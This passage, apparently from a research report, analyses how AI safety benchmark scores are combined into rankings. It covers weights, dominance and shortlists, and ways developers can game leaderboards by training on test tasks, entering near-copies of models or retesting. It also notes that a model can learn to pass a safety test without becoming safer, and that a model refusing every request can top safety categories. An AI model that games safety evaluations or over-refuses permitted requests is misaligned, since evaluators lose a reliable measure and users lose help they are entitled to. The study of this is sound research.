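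Scoring rules can have the same effect. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks in which models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities, but which have incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers. Their rankings of the same ten models had a correlation of only 0.29, and some models moved by up to five places. Yet a single component explained 95% of the variation in scores across the study's tasks, so rankings can disagree even when scores are strongly related.

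Models may also differ in how well their training happened to prepare them for a test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to give every model practice on a task before testing it. After this practice, the models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agreed much more closely. Nobody has shown that practice would have the same effect on rankings across harm categories, and practice on a safety test could teach a model to pass it without becoming safer.

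Small samples can also produce false patterns. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a small group of models seemed to show a trade-off between two tests of AI agents, but the trade-off disappeared when the sample grew to 18 models. This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from four *aiXamine* models.

If part of a suite's diversity comes from differences in test formats and scoring rules, its designers can make the ranking more stable by standardizing them, without dropping any harm category.

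### How likely the worst case is

The worst-case search looks for the noise or extra models that disrupt the ranking most, so ordinary changes are usually milder. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports simulations with 1,000-question test sets whose mix of questions was random, balanced by subject, or copied from one of two well-known evaluations. The overall order of the leaderboard could stay similar when the mix changed, but individual models still moved and some pairs swapped places.

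Ordinary changes, which take no large search to find, can also affect the top of a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high school world history questions by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length of answer. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than any of the 15. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind two models that had ranked below it.

A ranking can be stable even when diversity is high, since the trade-off between the two is an observed pattern and not a theorem. The earlier example with two cautious models and two permissive ones has a diversity of 0.89, well above the 0.67 expected for three random rankings. Yet pairwise majority ranks all four models without a cycle, and adding another model can't reverse the order of any pair. A single diversity score can't distinguish this kind of disagreement from the kinds that produce cycles.

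Averages can be stable even when benchmarks rank models differently, because an average also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while diversity depends only on ranks. The five benchmarks in the HELM Safety table rank its six models with a diversity of about 0.59, compared with 0.80 for random rankings. But the gaps on HarmBench are large enough that, with the published scores, the order by average stays the same as long as no benchmark has more than twice the weight of another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are close enough that rounding might affect their order. Under the same limit on weights, one model on OpenLLM could move 45 places.

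Designers who want a stable ranking above all could drop the categories that disagree with the rest. In *aiXamine*, privacy would be among the first categories dropped. The ranking would then be more stable, but it would omit the harm a hospital worries about most.

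## How far the order depends on the weights, and what can be settled without them

Deniz and colleagues tested how much the *aiXamine* ranking changes with the weights. They took the 15 models with the highest unweighted averages and rescored them under six sets of weights, one with equal weights and five for particular uses.

### Six sets of weights, four leaders

| Use | Categories with extra weight | First place | GPT-5's rank | GPT-4o's rank |
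|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | GPT-5 | 1 | 7 |
| Healthcare | Hallucination, privacy, safety | Claude-4.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Code assistant | Code security, adversarial robustness, jailbreaks | GPT-5 | 1 | 14 |
| Customer chatbot | Fairness, over-refusal, out-of-distribution robustness | Gemini 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Content moderator | Safety alignment, jailbreaks, over-refusal | GPT-5 | 1 | 12 |
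| Open research | Privacy, fairness, factual accuracy | GPT-4o | 3 | 1 |

The team compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.455 between any two of the six rankings, so on average two rankings put about 27% of the pairs in opposite orders.

GPT-4o moved furthest, by 13 places. It has the best privacy score of the 15 models and the worst jailbreak score, so its rank depends heavily on which of the two counts for more. Two of the Qwen3.5 models moved ten places because they resist almost every jailbreak but have the lowest privacy scores.

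Much of GPT-4o's advantage in privacy comes from one test. The privacy score is the average of four tests, one of which measures whether a model reveals email addresses from the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. GPT-4o scored 96 on it, Claude-4.5 scored 47 and GPT-5 scored 10. On the other three tests, each model averages about 89. A hospital choosing among these models by privacy score would in effect be choosing by 400 prompts about old email addresses, so it should first ask whether that is the kind of leak it is worried about.

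The change of leader also matters less than it seems, because GPT-5 never ranks below third and, when it isn't first, trails the leader by 0.4, 1.4 or 2.4 points. A company that picked GPT-5 without thinking about weights would lose little by these six measures. It could lose more by picking GPT-4o, which is 9.1 points behind the leader for code assistants.

The paper names the categories that each use emphasizes but doesn't give the weights. Deniz and colleagues call the weights one reasonable choice, based on the priorities in regulations and guidelines. Without their values, it's hard to judge whether the code-assistant weights are mild or extreme, and so whether a drop to fourteenth place should worry anyone.

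### Random weights

To check that the result didn't depend on those six choices, Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, with every possible set equally likely. These sets are often lopsided, with the largest of the nine weights averaging about 31% and the smallest about 1%.

Kendall's tau between the random rankings and the equal-weights ranking averaged 0.775, so about 11% of pairs switched order. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.455, which compares the six rankings with each other and covers only 15 models whose plain averages lie within seven points. The 0.775 covers all the models in the study, including some that average barely 50. No plausible weights would put those near the top, so pairs that match one of them with a top model keep their order, which raises tau. Equal weights are also in the middle of the possible range, so a random ranking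 will usually be closer to the equal-weights ranking than to another random one.

Deniz and colleagues conclude that broad tiers are stable but the order within them is not. That is fair if the tiers are very broad. One of the four models with the best equal-weights averages came first in 82% of the draws. But eight different models came first at least once, and on average only 67% of the equal-weights top five stayed in the top five.

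### A benchmark where the weights seem not to matter

Some multi-part scores barely change when the weights change. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on office tasks that require several software tools, such as registering a patient, taking a payment and notifying the patient. An agent should give each tool only the private facts that tool needs. For example, a symptom belongs in the clinical record but not in the payment note.

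The benchmark's overall privacy index is the plain average of five rates:

- how often the agent passes on a fact that a tool shouldn't receive
- the same rate with more weight on sensitive facts
- the same rate averaged over tools
- how often such facts end up in free text, such as notes and messages
- how often the agent leaks them in the middle of a task

Hu and colleagues tried three other sets of weights. The new rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.983, 0.983 and 0.933 with the original. Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, tends to be higher than Kendall's tau. For example, if two neighbors among nine agents swap places, the Spearman correlation is 0.983 and Kendall's tau is 0.944. Even allowing for that, the order changed far less than in *aiXamine*.

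This is probably because the rates are closely related. All five count private facts that reach the wrong tool, so an agent that leaks often will usually do badly on each. On the 1,000 tasks the team adapted from public benchmarks, the first four rates rank the agents almost identically, and no agent moves more than two places between them. By contrast, the rankings of the top 20 models in the nine *aiXamine* categories have an average correlation of 0.07.

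The results table leaves out the fifth rate, the mid-task rate, but it can be calculated from the index and the other four. On the adapted tasks, it is about 43% for Claude Opus 4.7, the worst of the nine agents, even though Claude has the second-lowest rate of leaks overall. MiniMax M2.7 has the best mid-task rate, about 22%. If the index dropped this rate and weighted the other four equally, MiniMax would fall from joint second to sixth and Kimi K2.5 from first to third. The new order's correlation with the original would be about 0.73.

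That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.983 that Hu and colleagues report for equal weights on four "core" components, averaged over the adapted tasks and a second set of invented ones. If the core components are the four in the table, the average can't be higher than about 0.87. So the benchmark supports the claim of stability less well than it supports the general explanation, which is that weights matter little when the rates agree and a lot when one component disagrees with the rest.

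### What dominance settles in *aiXamine*

When one model dominates another, people can rank the two without agreeing on weights. This is true of two of the 190 pairs among the top 20 *aiXamine* models. Qwen3.5-4B, which has the lowest average, does worse in all nine categories than two larger Qwen3.5 models, the 9B and the 122B. None of the other 19 models is dominated.

Chance would produce roughly the same result. If the nine categories were unrelated, dominance would rank only 1 pair in 256, or 0.7 of the 190 pairs on average.

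Dominance ranks more pairs when the models differ more in overall quality. GPT-5 beats Gemma3-1B, a very small Google model, in every category, but few buyers would choose between those two.

Combining categories also helps settle the order. Deniz and colleagues group their nine categories into three dimensions: safety and reliability (the four categories about ordinary use), security and robustness (the three stress tests), and privacy and fairness. The table shows what dominance can settle among the top 20 at each level of detail.

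| Scores compared | Pairs ranked, out of 190 | Undominated models |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tests | 0 | 20 |
| Nine categories | 2 | 19 |
| Three dimensions | 39 | 9 |
| One plain average | 190 | 1 |

The nine models left at the third level are GPT-5, Gemini 3, Gemma4-31B, Claude-4.5, GPT-120B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5-27B and Phi-4.

The 37 extra rankings still depend on weights, because each dimension is an average of its categories. GPT-5 ranks above Grok 4 in all three dimensions, although Grok 4 does better in three of the nine categories. Someone who thinks safety alignment matters far more than hallucination could reasonably reject that ranking. The result also depends on how the designers group the categories and on very small margins. Qwen3.5-27B dominates the 122B model at the dimension level, but its lead in safety and reliability is 0.005 points.

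Even the nine categories are averages of tests, which is why the first row of the table has no ranked pairs. On a test of harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection, the smallest Qwen model passes 99.8%, while the two larger ones pass 99.6% and 98.8%. Whether dominance ranks any models therefore depends on how finely the results are divided, and choosing that division already involves some judgments about which results can compensate for others.

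Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSight's tests of extreme dangers. No model was best on every risk, and some low-ranked models led on particular risks. A model that was best on every risk would have dominated all the others and made a buyer's choice easy. Without one, the shortlist could still be short, because two models could share all the first places between them and dominate the rest.

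### When a tenth of a point keeps a model on the list

Qwen3.5-35B is one of the 19 undominated models only because it beats the 122B model in safety alignment, by 85.51 to 85.42. It loses in the other eight categories.

The safety alignment score is an average of nine tests, and most of the difference between the 35B and 122B models comes from one that checks whether responses are toxic. The 35B model passed 289 of that test's 946 prompts and the 122B model passed 279. If the 122B model had passed eight more, it would have dominated the 35B model. A gap of ten prompts in 946 is about half a standard error, so the two models could easily be equally good on this test, or the 122B model could be better.

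Noise makes dominance look rarer than it is. Suppose one model is better than another in all nine categories, but by such small margins that each category's test has an 80% chance of ranking them correctly. If the errors are independent, all nine tests will rank them correctly only 13% of the time. A long list of undominated models may therefore include some that are actually worse than another model in every category.

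An automatic judge can add errors that more prompts won't remove. Deniz and colleagues had a second language model rescore the full suite, and its category scores correlated at 0.985 with the original judge's. That is reassuring for large gaps between models, but if the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, it still allows typical disagreements of two or three points, far more than the 0.09 points that separate the two Qwen models.

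If a judge were equally harsh on every model, the order within a category wouldn't change and neither would dominance. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* shows that changing the judge's instructions can affect models very unequally. The measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. With one set of instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate than GLM-5 (5.8% against 7.9%), and with another it had a higher one (16.8% against 15.0%). Rankings under different instructions still had an average tau of 0.89, so most of the order stayed the same. That is good enough for a broad ranking, but reversing two models in a single category can create or remove dominance between them.

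One remedy is to ignore small deficits, ranking one model above another if it is not more than a point behind in any category and is more than a point ahead in at least one. This removes two more of the 20 *aiXamine* models. Qwen3.5-35B falls below the 122B model, and Grok 4.1 falls below GPT-5 because GPT-5 trails by less than 0.4 points in over-refusal and out-of-distribution robustness and leads in every other category. The one-point tolerance is also a judgment. It should be based on the measurement error in each category, since a one-point gap is much stronger evidence of a real difference in a category with 10,000 prompts than in one with 500.

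### How much agreement about weights is enough

A minimum share for every category, as in the earlier example with models A and B, can settle more pairs than dominance does. With nine categories, an equal share is 11.1%. If each category must keep at least a share *f*, then a total of 9*f* is spread evenly, and the rest can go to any category. The case least favorable to a model puts all of the rest on the category where the model is furthest behind its rival. Its lead is then

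lead = 9f × average lead − (1 − 9f) × largest deficit

GPT-5 beats Claude-4.5 by 1.84 points on average, and its largest deficit is 9.33 points, in privacy. Setting the lead to zero gives *f* = 9.3%. GPT-5 is therefore certain to rank above Claude-4.5 only if every category has at least 9.3% of the weight.

The weights don't have to be close to equal for the order to hold. If eight categories have 9.3% each, privacy has about 26%, or 2.8 times as much as any other. The order changes only if privacy's weight is higher than that.

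| Rival | GPT-5's average lead | GPT-5's largest deficit | Minimum share that keeps GPT-5 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1.2 | 7.9 (fairness) | 9.6% |
| Claude-4.5 | 1.8 | 9.3 (privacy) | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 21.7 (privacy) | 9.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 6.5 | 0.4 (over-refusal) | 0.6% |
| Phi-4 | 6.8 | 14.9 (privacy) | 7.6% |

Grok 4.1 and Phi-4 trail GPT-5 by almost the same amount on average, but GPT-5's lead over Grok 4.1 depends much less on the weights. A buyer would have to put nearly all the weight on over-refusal or out-of-distribution robustness to prefer Grok 4.1, while one who cares a great deal about privacy could reasonably prefer Phi-4. A leaderboard that shows only averages omits this difference, which would be easy to report in an extra column.

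The same calculation for every pair gives the shortlist at each minimum, meaning the models that no other model beats under all permitted weights.

| Minimum share for each category | Largest share a category can have | Models on the shortlist, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 19 |
| 1% | 92% | 17 |
| 5.6% (half an equal share) | 56% | 11 |
| 9% | 28% | 5 |
| 10% | 20% | 1 |

A minimum of 1%, which is so low that hardly anyone could object to it, removes Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.5-35B, the same two models that a one-point tolerance removes. At 9%, the shortlist consists of Gemma4-31B and the four models that came first under one of the six sets of weights. At 10%, only GPT-5 is left.

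Instead of setting a minimum share for each category, people might agree that no category should count for more than some multiple of another. This is stricter on GPT-5 in one respect, because the least favorable weights can now favor all three categories where Claude-4.5 is ahead (privacy, jailbreaks and safety alignment). GPT-5's six leads over Claude-4.5 add up to 35.6 points and its three deficits to 19.0, so it stays ahead as long as no category has more than about 1.9 times the weight of another. It stays ahead of Grok 4.1 up to a multiple of about 88. Two experts who disagree about whether privacy matters twice as much as code security might therefore rank GPT-5 and Claude-4.5 differently, but they can be sure they agree about GPT-5 and Grok 4.1.

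Like any limits on weights, these minimums depend on the scales, but rescaling the correlation test has little effect. Scoring it as 100 times the correlation would raise the minimum share against Claude-4.5 from 9.3% to 9.5%. Leaving out the Enron test would have a larger effect, lowering the minimum to 8.3%. GPT-5 and Claude-4.5 would then be almost level on privacy, and GPT-5's largest deficit would be in jailbreaks.

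Modest agreement about weights therefore settles far more of the order than no agreement, but it doesn't settle the order of the best few models. Ranking those requires either nearly equal weights or a decision about which harm matters most for the job.

### Finding the shortlist with fewer comparisons

Testing every model equally in every category wastes effort on models that are clearly worse than another. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, propose a method for finding the undominated set when people compare two models' answers at a time, as on LMArena. It works like this:

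1. In each category, compare every model with opponents drawn at random, and record the share of comparisons it wins.
2. Look for the model whose status is clearest. It may be losing to a particular rival in every category by a wide margin, or it may be safely undominated.
3. If the margin is larger than chance could explain, settle that model's status and stop testing it, except as an opponent for others.
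4. Repeat until there are no margins left that are large enough, then collect more comparisons and start again.

The method relies on a proof that, within each category, win rates against random opponents rank the models in the same order as their underlying quality, provided the chance of winning a comparison rises with the difference in quality. The undominated set is therefore the same whether one uses qualities or win rates. The user chooses an acceptable chance of error, which was 5% in the experiments.

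Shan and colleagues replayed votes from three LMArena datasets. Their method found the right set in every trial and needed 4 to 17 times fewer comparisons than a version that kept testing every model.

| Dataset | Categories | Models | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 5 | 35 | 3 |
| Web search | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Images | 8 | 12 | 3 |

The general chat result is very different from 19 out of 20. If the five categories had been unrelated, about 22 of the 35 models would have been undominated. People who prefer a model's answers in one category evidently tend to prefer them in others, so dominance narrows the list well there. The list isn't short because of how dominance is defined, since Shan and colleagues drop a model only if another is better in every category, which if anything keeps more models. Safety categories that conflict with each other, such as jailbreak resistance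 and over-refusal, are a much harder case for dominance.

This approach needs many comparisons to separate models that are nearly tied. The number grows with the number of models and categories, and with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin requires four times as many. By a rough calculation, confirming a gap of 0.09 percentage points between two models that pass about 85% of prompts would take around a million prompts per model. That isn't worthwhile, because a gap that small wouldn't affect a sensible buyer's choice. It makes more sense to set a margin below which differences don't count and stop testing there.

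### Letting users choose the weights

If no single set of weights suits everyone, a leaderboard could let each user set their own. But developers see the results and adjust their next models accordingly. Over many rounds, they can end up fitting their models to the particular test questions, even if those questions stay secret, and the scores then stop predicting how the models will do on new questions.

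An ordinary leaderboard can be protected by the Ladder, a method that publishes a new score only when a model clearly beats the record. Submitters then learn almost nothing about the hidden questions from most submissions, and the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* shows why this defense weakens when users can choose any weights. Suppose three models arrive one after another, with these error rates on two criteria:

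| Model | First criterion | Second criterion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

With equal weights, model 2 sets a record and model 3 doesn't. But for a user who cares only about the second criterion, model 3 is the best so far by 30 points, so the leaderboard has to reveal its result too. With more criteria, more submissions can be the best so far under some choice of weights. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the number of test questions needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the square root of the number of submissions. Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 doubles its logarithm but multiplies its square root by ten.

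The paper's remedy, the Frontier Ladder, extends the original idea by keeping a new model's results only if, under some permitted set of weights, the model is clearly better than everything kept so far. It adds random noise to that check so that each decision reveals less about the hidden questions. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set again needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

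Limits on the weights help here as well. If each criterion in the example must have at least 40% of the weight, model 3's lowest possible error rate is 42%, against 40% for model 2, so model 3 never sets a record. An agreed range of weights therefore settles the order of more pairs of models and keeps the test set usable for longer. The proofs concern developers who exploit the feedback as effectively as possible, and it's still unknown how close ordinary model development comes to that.

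## Which methods are hardest to game

Developers can move up a leaderboard by making safer models, but there are often easier ways. Elections have the same problem. Suppose a voting rule uses voters' rankings to pick one winner, without using chance, and at least three candidates are able to win. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such a rule either lets one voter decide every election or sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ranking. Under the Borda count, for example, a voter can help a favorite by ranking its main rival last, even if that rival is the voter's second choice.

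The theorem is directly relevant to leaderboards where people vote, such as LMArena. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on about 100,000 LMArena votes. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes could raise a model by as many as 20 places. Many of those votes didn't involve the model and instead changed its competitors' scores.

The theorem matters less for a safety suite, because a harm category has no preferences and can't submit a false ranking. Developers are the ones with a motive to cheat, and they can change only their own model's scores. The theorem also shows only that manipulation is sometimes possible, not how much work it takes. Switching from rankings to scores doesn't avoid this result, though, because Gibbard proved a more general version that covers voters who give grades.

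### Training on the test as bribery

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (May 2026), Gordienko and three colleagues measure how much work manipulation takes. They treat each task as a voter, and a developer who trains a model on a task's test data as bribing that voter. The bribe moves the developer's model up in that task's ranking without reordering the others. It takes the same work however far the model rises, so the developer may as well push it to the top.

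Finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is provably NP-hard under the Borda count, and therefore under mean win rate when there are no ties. No known method solves every large case quickly. The plain average is easier to game. If all tasks cost the same, the developer picks the ones where the model has the most room to improve. Under the Borda count, training on a task takes wins away from some rivals and not others, so the developer has to find a set of tasks that works against every rival at once.

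NP-hardness gives little protection in practice. When all tasks cost the same, a fast method never needs more than one and a half times the minimum number of tasks, plus one. The team also found exact answers for thousands of models, and all its computations took at most about two hours on a laptop. With nine categories, a computer can try all 512 possible sets.

### How many tasks a developer has to train on

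The study measures a leaderboard's robustness by the smallest number of tasks a developer must train on to bring a given model to first place. The team calculated this number for every model on two benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models) and a version of MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models). The table shows the median for all models and for the quarter with the highest averages.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard, all | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter | MMLU, all | MMLU, top quarter |
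|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13 | 9 | 16 | 6.5 |
| Median score | 12 | 10 | 23 | 9.5 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 12 | 29 | 18 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 18 | 44.5 | 21 |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig in every column, though among the best MMLU models, rigging it takes only three more subjects than rigging pairwise majority. Those models matter most, since a developer near the top has the best chance of reaching first place. Pairwise majority is also slightly harder to rig by training on only a few tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.33% of models could reach first place under pairwise majority by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.98% under the average.

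An invented example shows why mean win rate is hard to game. Suppose the leader scores 75 on each of 24 tasks and beats 95% of the other models on each, while the developer's model scores 50 and beats half of them. Training on a task raises the developer's model to 100 on that task. Under the average, each trained task puts it 25 points ahead of the leader, which offsets an untrained task where it is 25 points behind, so training on 12 tasks produces a tie. Under mean win rate, winning a task by 25 points counts no more than winning it by one. The leader still beats nearly every other model on the trained tasks, so the developer's model gains little ground on the leader from each one and has to train on 22 tasks to catch up. Under pairwise majority, training on 12 tasks is enough to tie because the developer's model then wins half the tasks.

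The example assumes, as the study does, that training on a task produces a perfect score and has no effect on other tasks. Real leaks may raise scores only partly and make the model worse elsewhere. The assumption also makes the average look especially easy to game. If training raised scores only to 80, and that still earned first place on each task, the developer in the example would need to train on 20 tasks under the average and still 22 under mean win rate.

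Neither benchmark tests safety, but the same calculation works for the five *aiXamine* models. The table shows how many of the nine categories each developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming training raised the score in each of those categories to 100.

| Model | Plain average | Mean win rate | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
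| Claude-4.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Phi-4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The average is again the easiest to game. GPT-4o could take first place by training on jailbreaks alone, because it would gain 48.6 points there and trails GPT-5 by only 34.6 points in total across the nine categories. But mean win rate no longer has a clear advantage over pairwise majority. Because there are so few models and the categories vary so much, the leader wins only two-thirds of its comparisons, which makes it much easier to catch than a leader that beats almost every other model on every task.

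### Entering weak siblings

Mean win rate has another weakness, which the bribery study acknowledges but doesn't measure. The order of two models can depend on which other models are included, and a developer could exploit this by entering slightly worse versions of its own model.

If OpenAI entered copies of GPT-4o that scored a fraction of a point lower in every category, each copy would lose to GPT-4o in all nine categories, to Gemini 3 in seven and to GPT-5 in six. The table counts wins using unrounded scores.

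| Models compared | Gemini 3 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five models | 24 | 23 | 15 |
| With one copy of GPT-4o | 31 | 29 | 24 |
| With five copies of GPT-4o | 59 | 53 | 60 |

GPT-4o goes from joint third to first without improving. Each copy raises GPT-4o's score relative to a rival's by the number of categories in which GPT-4o is ahead of that rival. Enough copies can therefore lift a model above any rival that it beats in even one category. Under the average or pairwise majority, adding copies would not change the order of the original five models.

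Fleisig and colleagues found that this works on real votes too. LMArena's scoring formula behaves like the Borda count, and adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised one model from 19th place to 4th. A developer can use copies of anyone's model, as long as it usually loses to the developer's own model and beats that model's rivals. Most of the gains were smaller, and the average was 2.7 places.

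As a defense, Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but left the average gain about the same. Their proposal resembles Nauru's voting rule, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. Researchers have documented effective manipulation in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count, but the same tricks seem to work far less well in Nauru.

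The publisher of a safety suite usually decides which models to include, so it could use a simpler defense and calculate every model's win rate against a fixed panel of reference models. Adding a model then couldn't change the order of the others. The panel would need replacing as models improve, and each replacement could change the order.

Siblings can also help a developer through luck, whatever the method. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each copy to a lottery ticket, because test results are noisy and a developer benefits from its luckiest entry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before publishing a model that took second place. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best result would be about two standard errors too high. With a pass rate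 of 80%, averaged over nine categories of 1,000 prompts each, that is about 0.8 points, or two-thirds of GPT-5's lead over Gemini 3.

As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose making developers rank their own models in advance. If the results contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest score among them, so a lucky copy gains nothing. But their analysis assumes that users share one underlying scale of quality. When harm categories disagree, as in the GPT-4o example, copies can change the order even without luck, and this remedy wouldn't stop that.

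### Gaming the other approaches

The bribery study doesn't cover partial orderings or minimum standards, so how they would hold up is a matter of argument, not measurement.

The undominated set is easy to get into, because a model that leads in one category can't be dominated. By the study's measure, developers would need to train each model on at most one category to get it in. A version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick several winners, but it exempts rules that always include every voter's favorite. The undominated set is exempt because it includes every category's favorite, which is also why a developer can get a model in with so little training.

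If a suite scored only safety alignment and jailbreak resistance, a model that refuses every request could get 100 on both. It would then dominate GPT-5, which has 95.6 and 90.2, and might be the only model on the shortlist. Adding an over-refusal category, where the model that refuses everything would score zero, would put GPT-5 back on the shortlist. The other model would stay on it too, because it would still lead in the first two categories. A minimum standard for over-refusal would remove it. So would requiring each of the three categories to have at least 10% of the weight, because GPT-5 would then have the higher weighted score under every permitted set of weights.

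Real models show a milder form of this. Among the top 20 models that Deniz and colleagues list, Claude-3.5 has the best safety alignment score, 99.3, and the worst over-refusal score, 67.2. Ranking first in safety alignment keeps it in the undominated set, however many harmless requests it refuses.

On the other hand, a place on a long shortlist isn't worth much, and removing a rival from the list is hard. To remove Gemini 3, GPT-5 would have to catch up in all four categories where it trails. Adding a slightly worse copy of a model doesn't help either, because the original dominates the copy and the copy can't change the order of any other pair.

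Minimum standards encourage developers to stop at the pass mark, because further improvement earns nothing. With a minimum of 60 in every *aiXamine* category, Phi-4 would need only 1.6 more points on hallucination and 3.2 on jailbreaks to pass. To top the plain average, it would need about 61 more points in total. Passing therefore takes much less improvement than ranking first, but the developer has to improve the model where it is weakest, which may be what a safety team wants.

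Developers can also repeat a test until their model passes. If a model has a 30% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A certifier can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or by judging the model on all of them together.

Weighted scores encourage developers to work on whichever category raises the total with the least work. If a point of privacy takes five times as much work as a point of over-refusal and both have the same weight, a developer who cares only about the ranking will work on over-refusal. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a common benchmark can lead competing developers to invest in the same capabilities. With a safety suite, they could all improve the same easy category and neglect the same hard one.

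In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model this competition as a game in which developers can put effort into gains that count only on the benchmark. They prove that current evaluation practice generally leads to no stable outcome, because someone can usually gain by putting in just enough effort to overtake a close rival. They propose that the evaluator give every model the same training on the task before testing it, which uses up the easy gains and makes further ones take much more effort. In their case study, after 3,000 of these training steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking.

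This is harder to use for safety because the evaluator would need permission to train each company's model, and a buyer needs to know how the model behaves as released, not after extra safety training.

### What happens to the categories that a suite drops

Testing is expensive, so designers may want to keep only a few categories that represent the rest. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) defines what it means for a small set of metrics to represent a larger one. The designer picks a group size, *g*. For example, if *g* is 3 and a model is in the top three on six of the original metrics, it must be in the top three on at least two of the chosen ones. The rule applies to every model and every cutoff, from first place to last.

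The team tested this on BIG-bench, HELM and a set of hospital safety measures, all of which already have shorter versions in use. BIG-bench's, for example, keeps 24 of 141 metrics. In all three cases, the team's method found an even smaller set that represented the full one more finely. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker for short suites. With nine categories, 20 models and *g* = 3, the guarantee is only that about nine categories, the full set, will be enough.

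A subset of metrics that preserves the order of today's models may not cover every harm. Procaccia and colleagues therefore also let designers name groups of metrics that must be represented in the subset. The number guaranteed from each group is its size divided by *g*, rounded down. If *aiXamine* applied this to its 46 tests with *g* = 4, it would have to keep at least one of its four privacy tests, but it could drop all three jailbreak robustness tests and its only out-of-distribution robustness test. Designers who want to cover every harm should require at least one test from each category. Which test they keep also matters, since nearly all of GPT-4o's privacy lead over GPT-5 comes from the Enron test.

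Shortening a suite works best when its tests give largely redundant results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two factors capture much of the information in 133 benchmarks, and tests how well scores on up to ten benchmarks predict the rest. The benchmarks it selects mostly measure capabilities such as mathematics, science and coding. *aiXamine*'s privacy scores are only weakly related to most other categories, so there is much less reason to expect the other categories to predict them.

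Dropping a category also changes what developers work on. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues show that a fixed, published set of tasks gives developers no incentive to improve on anything outside it. If a suite drops privacy because the other categories produce nearly the same ranking without it, developers can let privacy get worse without falling in the ranking. If they do, the ranking no longer represents the full set of categories.

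Truong and colleagues suggest choosing the tasks at random and keeping the choice secret until the test. Developers who don't know which tasks will count do best by improving on all the possible ones. But choosing tasks at random makes the scores noisier. If a suite tested Claude-4.5 on three of the nine categories at random, the model's average would typically be about six points away from its nine-category average, more than three times the gap between Claude-4.5 and GPT-5. Testing more tasks each time reduces the noise but also shows developers sooner which tasks to expect. A safety suite could avoid most of the noise by testing every category each time and randomizing only the prompts within each category.
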